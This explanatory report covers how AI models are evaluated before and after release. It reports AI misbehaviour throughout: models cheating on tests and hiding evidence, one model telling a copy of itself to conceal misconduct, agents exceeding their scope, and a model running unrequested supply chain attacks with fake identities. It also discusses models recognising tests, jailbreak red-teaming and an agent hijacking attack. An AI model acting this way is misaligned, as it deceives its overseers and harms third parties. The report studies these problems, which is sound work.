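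According to thezvi, the model METR studied as a forerunner of Mythos 5.2 was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings are therefore conservative when applied to the released model.

### Tests of behaviour

Apollo tests both whether a model can sabotage a project and whether it is inclined to, since a model can have the ability without the inclination, or the reverse. It can test ability by instructing the model to try. Testing inclination requires a situation that gives the model a reason and an opportunity, but no instruction. For example, Apollo might give an agent a goal and then let it find a sign that the developers want something else. Apollo watches whether the agent switches off its oversight, alters data or copies itself elsewhere, then asks it what it did to see if it lies.

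A model can score very well on tests of a harmful capability and still seldom use that capability in behaviour tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tasks measuring the ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than people. A month later, tests in Apollo's scenarios found low rates of sabotage and covert deception in GPT-5.4, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex.

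In July 2026 Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Apollo tested for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming, in which the situation gives the model both a goal and a reason to hide it. It found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

That finding is only as reassuring as the older models are. Apollo went further in 2025, judging GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. In its headline findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it only compares them with older models. A comparison is easier to defend because the same flaws in the scenarios affect both models, but a series of comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk. Each model could be slightly worse than the last and still be judged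 "not substantially" worse.

Other testers did find that GPT-5.6 had become worse in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks the model went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. METR noted that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. These findings are compatible with Apollo's, since a model can overstep and cover up a shortcut without having any larger plan. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve a long-term goal.

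The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR still found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it had been fairly open and OpenAI had caught it, reported it and avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look better. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also notice something more serious, such as systematic power-seeking. It said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

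If visible misbehaviour is reassuring and its absence is suspicious, it is hard to see what a model could do in a test to fully reassure METR. METR says that behaviour in tests can't show whether training is removing bad behaviour or only hiding it. To check that, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment evaluation doesn't provide.

### What a clean result proves

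If an evaluator runs a model 300 times and it never misbehaves, this is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it may seem. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result, assuming the runs are independent.

If the model has a chance p of failing on any one run, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%. So pn is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

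If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. But a model that fails 1% of the time will fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions that software can grade, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

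Evaluators can't tell from a clean result whether the true failure rate is near 1% or zero.

OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. An evaluator who checked 300 random turns would have about a 97% chance of seeing no violations, and would need to check roughly 35,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same arithmetic would apply to a more serious failure that was equally rare, such as an agent deleting a company's records.

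The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound for 300 runs doubles to 2%. Another assumption is that the runs are independent, which is often untrue. An evaluator might get 300 runs by repeating ten scenarios 30 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, these are closer to ten independent runs than to 300, and ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, but it is less accurate for small n.) The evaluator would then learn more from 30 new scenarios than from another 300 repetitions of the old ones.

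### Unrepresentative tasks and evaluation awareness

Even with a perfect grader and independent runs, the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Pollsters would have the same problem if they tried to learn about a whole country by questioning 300 people outside one railway station. The problem is worse for AI models because nobody has a full list of situations to sample fairly from, especially for an agent that will encounter other people's files and websites. Mallen told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

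Tests can get closer to real use by starting from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each, had the new model write another and graded it automatically. The harassment estimate came from this method. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the rates observed in actual use. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

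That is quite accurate, but the sample leaves out a lot. OpenAI used only text conversations from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let it use their data, and replaced only the final reply. The method therefore can't show what a new model would do over a long session in which each of its actions changes what comes next. Outside evaluators can't easily repeat the method because they don't have the conversations.

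Evaluation awareness creates a different problem. A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the model notices a small difference and behaves better because of it. If the model recognised the test in 43% of 300 runs and always behaved well in those, only the other 171 runs would provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The bound would rise from 1% to about 1.8%.

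That calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random, so the loss may be less tolerable than it looks. The model is more likely to recognise dramatic tests, such as a scenario in which an agent happens to find its own shutdown order in a colleague's email. Evaluators also hope to catch the most dangerous behaviour in these scenarios. If the model recognises every one of them, 300 clean runs, or even three million, would not show how it would act in the real situation.

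Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness by reading the model's reasoning. Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was facing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The drop might mean that the model recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised just as many but wrote about it less. A count of what the model writes can't separate the two. Progress is also not steady across the industry. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

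Anthropic has tried to detect when its models treat a situation as a test by examining their internal activity. One AI model reviews each transcript from the company's automated behaviour tests, using tools that read the tested model's internal activity. A second model then scores how far the tested model privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the critic cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

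cheema gives Anthropic credit for measuring this at all, but objects that it offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is a good one. What matters for the failure rate is whether the model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway would leave the calculation intact, and Anthropic's written guidance for Claude does ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

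Apollo has also studied whether models behave well because they have better aims or because they have learned what a grader rewards. In a July 2026 paper, it found that the reinforcement learning used on production models increases reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model could mislead an evaluator without any secret plan, because it would behave well wherever it expected to be graded.

Apollo has sometimes had to limit its conclusions. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on a training method that significantly reduced scheming in tests, but warned that the models' growing ability to recognise those tests complicated the results. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because evaluation awareness had made the initial results hard to interpret and Apollo would have needed new experiments to get around it. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for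 Frontier AI Models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo expected these experiments to take "a significant amount of time". If Apollo had instead published a low rate of bad behaviour with a caveat, many readers would have forgotten the caveat.

### Harm caused by the tests

Tests of hacking and autonomy can also cause damage. Evaluators may give tools to a model with reduced safeguards and tell it to break into a system. Only the isolation of the test environment then keeps the attack from reaching computers outside the test.

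Test environments failed to contain models several times in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face in July began as a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. In other cases, a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, so the models could reach real organisations' systems. The two kinds of accident need different remedies. A partner can catch a misconfiguration by checking the network before the test starts, but an agent that looks for a way out can also find weaknesses nobody knew about.

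Cheating makes this more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol got the hidden answers by exploiting its test environment, and a model that does this in a coding test may also do it in a hacking test, where it has better tools and a reason to use them. A high rate of cheating is therefore a sign of containment risk as well as a problem for the statistics.

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. A model can't complete an impossible task honestly, so staff can see whether it admits that it failed or looks for a way around the rules. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, but acknowledges that the tests still have limits. For example, a model may have read about the real incidents and recognise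 the test scenarios based on them.

Outsiders have begun to investigate accidents as well as models. METR's *Updates* described in July what such an investigation should find out and what access it would need, and in August METR examined the Hugging Face attack. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as critical security systems, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent can edit its own logs, an investigator may never learn that it left the test environment.

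Outside evaluators can also be a security risk. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Theft of a key to a model with reduced safeguards would be far more serious, and each additional organisation that tests such a model is another place from which a key could be stolen.

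Stricter isolation would prevent some of these accidents but make the tests less informative. An agent cut off from the internet can't do much of the work that people will use it for, and an office with no outside connections and three invented colleagues is easy for a model to recognise as a test. A more realistic environment gives evaluators better evidence about the model, but they have to be more certain that the model can't get out.

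## Trials with users before and during release

People who use a model for their own work bring real files and deadlines to it, so a company that gives them early access doesn't have to invent a convincing situation. But the company learns less about each failure. An evaluator knows what the task was and what a good answer would look like, while a company watching its users may only learn that someone pressed a thumbs-down button or closed the app.

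### Staff, invited testers and professionals

When employees try a new version, their complaints can reach the people training it the same day. OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend a lot of time with each model before launch. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and they judge whether the new version is helpful and respectful in practice. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and says they are meant to catch problems that automated tests and user statistics miss.

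Vibe checks mostly produce opinions, which staff can act on by changing the training, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or arguing for a delay. But employees are unusual users, because they know what the model is supposed to do and few of them are teenagers or new to chatbots.

In a trusted-tester or alpha programme, the company invites outsiders to use an unfinished product, normally on condition that they keep its details confidential. It collects their bug reports, feature requests and examples of good and bad results. Some programmes ask for research instead. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, which took applications until January 10, 2025, offered safety researchers early access to its next frontier models. The researchers could build new evaluations, or demonstrate under controlled conditions how a model's advanced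 reasoning might cause serious harm. Staff can rerun an evaluation on later models, so it may stay useful long after the researcher's access ends. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red-teaming.

OpenAI fell out with some of the artists it had invited to test Sora, its video generator. In November 2024 they put a working connection to the unreleased tool on Hugging Face, where anyone could make videos with it, and addressed an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, pointed out that they had leaked access to the model and not its weights, which would have been far more damaging to leak. OpenAI could therefore end the leak by shutting off access, and TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reports that it did so after about three hours.

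The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the artists objected to the terms of the programme, not to AI art. The group said hundreds of artists had looked for errors and given feedback to a company worth about $150 billion, and in return got only the chance to enter a competition to have their films shown. OpenAI also wanted to approve every video before they posted it. The group concluded that the programme was more about publicity than criticism.

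OpenAI replied that nobody had to take part, give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards. It also pointed to the free access and grants it offered. This answers any suggestion that OpenAI forced the artists to work, but not the complaint about pay, because any advice that shaped the product had value to OpenAI even if they gave it voluntarily. The rule about approving videos is also hard to defend as a way of testing. A company has good reason to keep quiet about an unfinished product for a while, but if it chooses which test videos appear, the public will mostly see the successes.

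Companies also ask professionals to try a model on the kind of work they do. A physician, for example, could give it anonymised cases, mark the mistakes and write down what a good answer must include. Staff could then use the corrected answers as training examples and the physician's criteria to grade later versions. In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) found that people in the industry mentioned this kind of consultation more often than any other method when asked how their companies involve outsiders. It usually meant asking experts in a field about a product's design or usability. Two interviewees said that companies often bring in experts in place of laypeople. That leaves a gap, because physicians can tell whether medical advice is correct but are worse than patients at judging whether it is frightening or impossible to follow.

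### Limited previews

In a limited preview, selected customers use a model for real work while the company withholds it from everyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it began sharing with partners in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security holes, and refused to release it publicly for fear of misuse. According to Mint's *Why Mythos could be launching sooner than you think*, users had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software by May.

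Anthropic also learned from the preview that people were struggling to check, report and repair vulnerabilities as fast as Mythos found them, whereas finding them had previously been the slow part of securing software. A test of the model alone would probably not have shown this. It matters for the timing of a wider release because an attacker with a similar model could still exploit a vulnerability that defenders know about but haven't repaired.

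The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and shows what the model can do for defenders. A preview with chosen partners provides much less evidence about misuse, because the company picks organisations it trusts, and they have good reason to behave well and keep their access. Anthropic did not claim otherwise. It said at the time that no company had strong enough safeguards for models of this kind, and that it would release such models generally once it had developed those safeguards.

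OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, so it has far fewer people to learn from about the model's riskiest abilities than about its everyday behaviour.

### A/B tests on live traffic

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some of its existing users to a new version of a model and leaves others with the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the model. OpenAI runs small A/B tests after a new version has passed its safety checks. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

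The number of users needed depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. Suppose there are two groups of n users, and a share p of users approve of the model. Luck alone will make the two groups' approval rates differ, typically by about √(2p(1−p)/n), which is the standard error of the difference. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both conditions, the real difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1−p)/δ², or about 16p(1−p)/δ² users per group.

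If half the users approve, p(1−p) is 0.25. To detect a change of half a percentage point (δ = 0.005), the company needs 4/0.000025, or 160,000, users in each arm. Because δ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users.

| Change in approval, starting from 50% | Users needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |
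| 0.1 points | 4 million |
| 0.01 points | 400 million |

These are numbers of people who give a rating. Ten ratings from one person count for much less than one rating each from ten people, and users who never press either button do not affect the approval figure.

If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, and all of those users changed from approving to disapproving, approval would fall by 0.01 percentage points. To detect that drop, the test would need 800 million people in its two arms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a test that included all of them would have been too small.

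Counting the harm directly is much easier. If the old version harms one user in 10,000 and the new one harms two in 10,000, a trial with about 240,000 users per arm can detect the difference. But staff have to know what harm to look for and have a way to record it. Even if they find no cases among 160,000 users, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 53,000 under the 3/n rule.

An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. If six users in every hundred start approving of a model after an update and five others stop, approval rises by one percentage point. That looks like a modest success, even if all five came to the model in distress.

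Harm that develops slowly is even harder to detect. A two-week test can't detect a dependence that takes six months to develop, and in the meantime harm may look like success in the measurements. People may well give a thumbs-up when a chatbot tells them their bad business plan is brilliant, and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot will use it more, which raises the usage figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

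OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 it prepared an update that combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight given to each score shapes how the model behaves. The update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its main score, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It also found cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was generally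 true.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Its research on emotional reliance was not part of the launch process either.

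OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the new version as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and decided on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly, to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

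In its first account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts a few days later, in a longer account published on May 2.

A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by them. If people tend to reward flattery, that bias affects the training and the test in the same direction, so the test can't correct it. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

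The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks, but that is easier to see in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, that odd models are common, and that testers have trouble telling exactly what is wrong with one. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If this happens often, letting any tester stop a launch would block many harmless updates. A more practical rule would be to delay the launch until staff have found a way to measure what made the testers uneasy. In this case, they could have shown the old and new versions a set of bad plans and counted how often each version praised them.

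OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase first. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it was exploring ways to bring broader public opinion into ChatGPT's default behaviour.

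Some of this has had visible results. OpenAI published a study of public opinion in August 2025. In 2026, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real past conversations, which was a considerable improvement on a fixed set of test questions. The most important promise is harder to check because OpenAI did not say how sycophantic a model would have to be to fail, or who could block a launch based on a tester's judgment. If OpenAI has since dropped an update because its testers disliked it, outsiders would not know unless the company told them.

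### Anonymous models on public sites

Companies can also test an unreleased model on the public without revealing whose it is. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores that work much like chess ratings, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. LMArena (2025), as the organisation was then called, said it had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

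Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site gives a company's model an anonymous label and collects at least 1,000 votes, unless the company withdraws the model first. Arena then privately tells the company the score and removes the model. It also gives companies data from the conversations, with personal details removed, to help them improve their models. An earlier version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, limited the shared data to samples of up to 20% of the votes. A company can use the score to choose between versions of a model and the conversations to train the next one.

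*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this arrangement distorts the public ranking. It found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 of Google's between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. A company that tests many versions can choose to publish only the best score, which will be too high on average because some of it is luck.

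Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the better of two copies will score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

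Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error, so the experiment had shown nothing unusual. The intervals do overlap, but a company that can pick its best result benefits from random variation of this size, so the problem remains.

Arena had a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give one simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another of about 50 points from testing twenty. These can't both follow from the same assumptions, since testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers choose to put into the simulation. It calculated that a company would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. It also denied having a secret policy, pointing out that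 it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and allowed any company to submit several versions.

New votes remove the luck from a score, but they don't stop a company from choosing the version that best suits the people who vote. If voters like cheerful answers, the most cheerful version will keep its high score however many of them vote. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Meta tested was customised to appeal to human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena argues that helping companies find their best models is a good thing. That is true as long as the version people prefer in a quick comparison is also the one that serves them best, which OpenAI had found reason to doubt with GPT-4o in the same month.

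The two sides also disagreed about the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with published weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an AI model, so the experiment did not show what would happen with real voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a company can gain a lot on this kind of test without making its model much better at anything else.

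Arena has since adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues suggested. It publishes a list of retired models, and it labels the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until the released version has enough votes. But companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw them. The researchers had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

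Some companies now release anonymous models for people to use in their daily work. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to many models, has offered several under code names. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) traced some of them to their makers in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). Pony Alpha was an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, and Hunter Alpha was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. In August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared. It could handle very long documents, and programmers could connect it to their coding agents. Hindustan Times reported in *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* that it was free for a week with almost no limits.

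The company behind such a model receives the requests that programmers send it, so it can see how the model handles real code over many steps. It also hears opinions that don't depend on its reputation. 极客公园 describes the practice as marketing as well, because programmers abroad who would ignore a release from a little-known Chinese company may try a free mystery model and then argue about who made it. People who try a model for these reasons may not be typical of later customers, and they can't look up who is receiving their code.

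### Asking the public how a model should behave

User trials show which answers people like, but a company may also want to know what rules people think a model should follow. OpenAI sets out such rules in its Model Spec, which it uses in training and evaluating its models, so a change to the document can eventually change how they behave. When OpenAI published the first draft in 2024, it invited comments through a web form for two weeks, VentureBeat reported. It later ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a subsequent exercise of similar size.

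OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person was given between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the whole Model Spec. One of its models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

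The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Model Spec, rather than with the Model Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had earlier learned from human preference data, and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The model may therefore have ranked some answers as people would because of its training, even where the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI also chose the requests, and all participants had to be able to read English.

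OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the responses of a million people. Staff then reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

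Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues had interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts, most of whom were already interested in public participation. They found little sign of even this much consultation. Few interviewees could describe a project they had worked on themselves. They said that such work was expensive, that nobody in the company was clearly responsible for it, and that publishing the methods might reveal something to competitors. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

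They also found it harder to consult people about a general-purpose model than about a particular product. One interviewee described a meeting where members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company thought it achieved little. Product teams got clearer answers because people knew what they were being asked about. OpenAI avoids some of this vagueness by using specific requests and answers, but participants then judge each case separately. Someone may prefer a persuasive political answer in a single conversation without considering what would happen if the model gave similar answers to millions of people.

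Twelve interviews are too few to describe an industry, and these took place before companies had much experience with ChatGPT's large audience. Groves and colleagues mainly concluded that participants got no power to make decisions. To compare the methods, they used a scale of public participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom to control by citizens at the top. They put surveys and requests for comment in the lowest group and user testing in the middle one, which the scale's author called tokenism. On that scale, OpenAI's web form was at the bottom, and its later exercise was not much higher.

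OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping the final decision, because it has to consider risks that participants can't see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. That doesn't explain why it never showed participants the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misread what some of them meant, and that it would have to go back and ask them to be sure.

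## Government testing and the rules on outside evaluation

Governments can require outside testing, but in the United States and Britain, government testing of unreleased models is mostly voluntary for developers. CAISI and AISI can examine a model before release only with the developer's agreement, and neither can block the release. The European Union has a binding law, but companies have some choice in how they comply.

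### Agreements with the developers

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to test models jointly with its American counterpart. The American institute, part of NIST, announced its first agreements with developers that August. MeriTalk names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

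In May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure seems to include tests done after release, so it is not a count of pre-deployment evaluations. CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's announcement.

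These arrangements depend on good relations between companies and officials. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and lawmakers' proposals to grant it had not passed. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement, so a political dispute does not necessarily end testing.

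### How a government test works

The models that developers give CAISI often have reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can test them in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which also gives regular feedback. The agreements let CAISI share information that developers can use to improve their products, but any improvements are voluntary.

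Access to secrets can change how a tester judges an answer. Suppose a model explains how to fix a problem in producing a toxin. A private biologist can tell whether the advice is correct, but an official who knows why a hostile state's weapons programme failed can also tell whether the advice would have saved it. The official may not be able to explain that judgement to the public, or even to most of the developer's staff.

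Governments can also draw on their own security agencies. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network for a recent hacking test, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences.

AISI measures what models can do without safeguards and also tests the safeguards by attacking them. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, AISI described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time a human attacker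 needs may not be a good guide to how long a safeguard will last.

AISI publishes many of its methods and results, including ones that embarrass developers. CAISI's announcement in May gave the number of its evaluations but no findings about the unreleased models. Classified testing can help a developer that receives the feedback, but outsiders can't judge how good the test was or whether the developer acted on the feedback.

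### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. In September of that year, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in the product. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

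CAISI's testers combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI model. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the software flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. A specialist in only software security or only AI security could easily have made the same mistake.

The quick repair is a good argument for voluntary cooperation, since OpenAI could act without first settling a legal dispute with CAISI. It was also an easy case, because OpenAI could fix the product without retraining a model or delaying a launch, and had a strong commercial reason to do so. CAISI had received early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so the flaws had reached users.

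AISI tested a different part of the same product, the safeguards against biological misuse, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, examined whether the model would attempt a supply chain attack without being asked. In such an attack, the attacker puts harmful code into software that other people will then install. AISI gave Astra a security task in a simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the task's scope.

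Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. All the targets were simulated. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the filters meant to block cyberattacks switched off.

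Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Unclear instructions may explain some of the 29.2%, but not all of it. To check this, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

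OpenAI's own alignment evaluations had been more favourable, finding Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

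Both sets of results can be right. A model may overstep less often in ordinary work and more often in a long hacking task, where it has the tools and an obvious reason to. An average over tens of thousands of tasks would barely reflect a problem confined to a few of them. The broad simulation is probably more relevant to customers who use Astra for office work, while AISI's result is a cause for concern for anyone who lets it run security tests.

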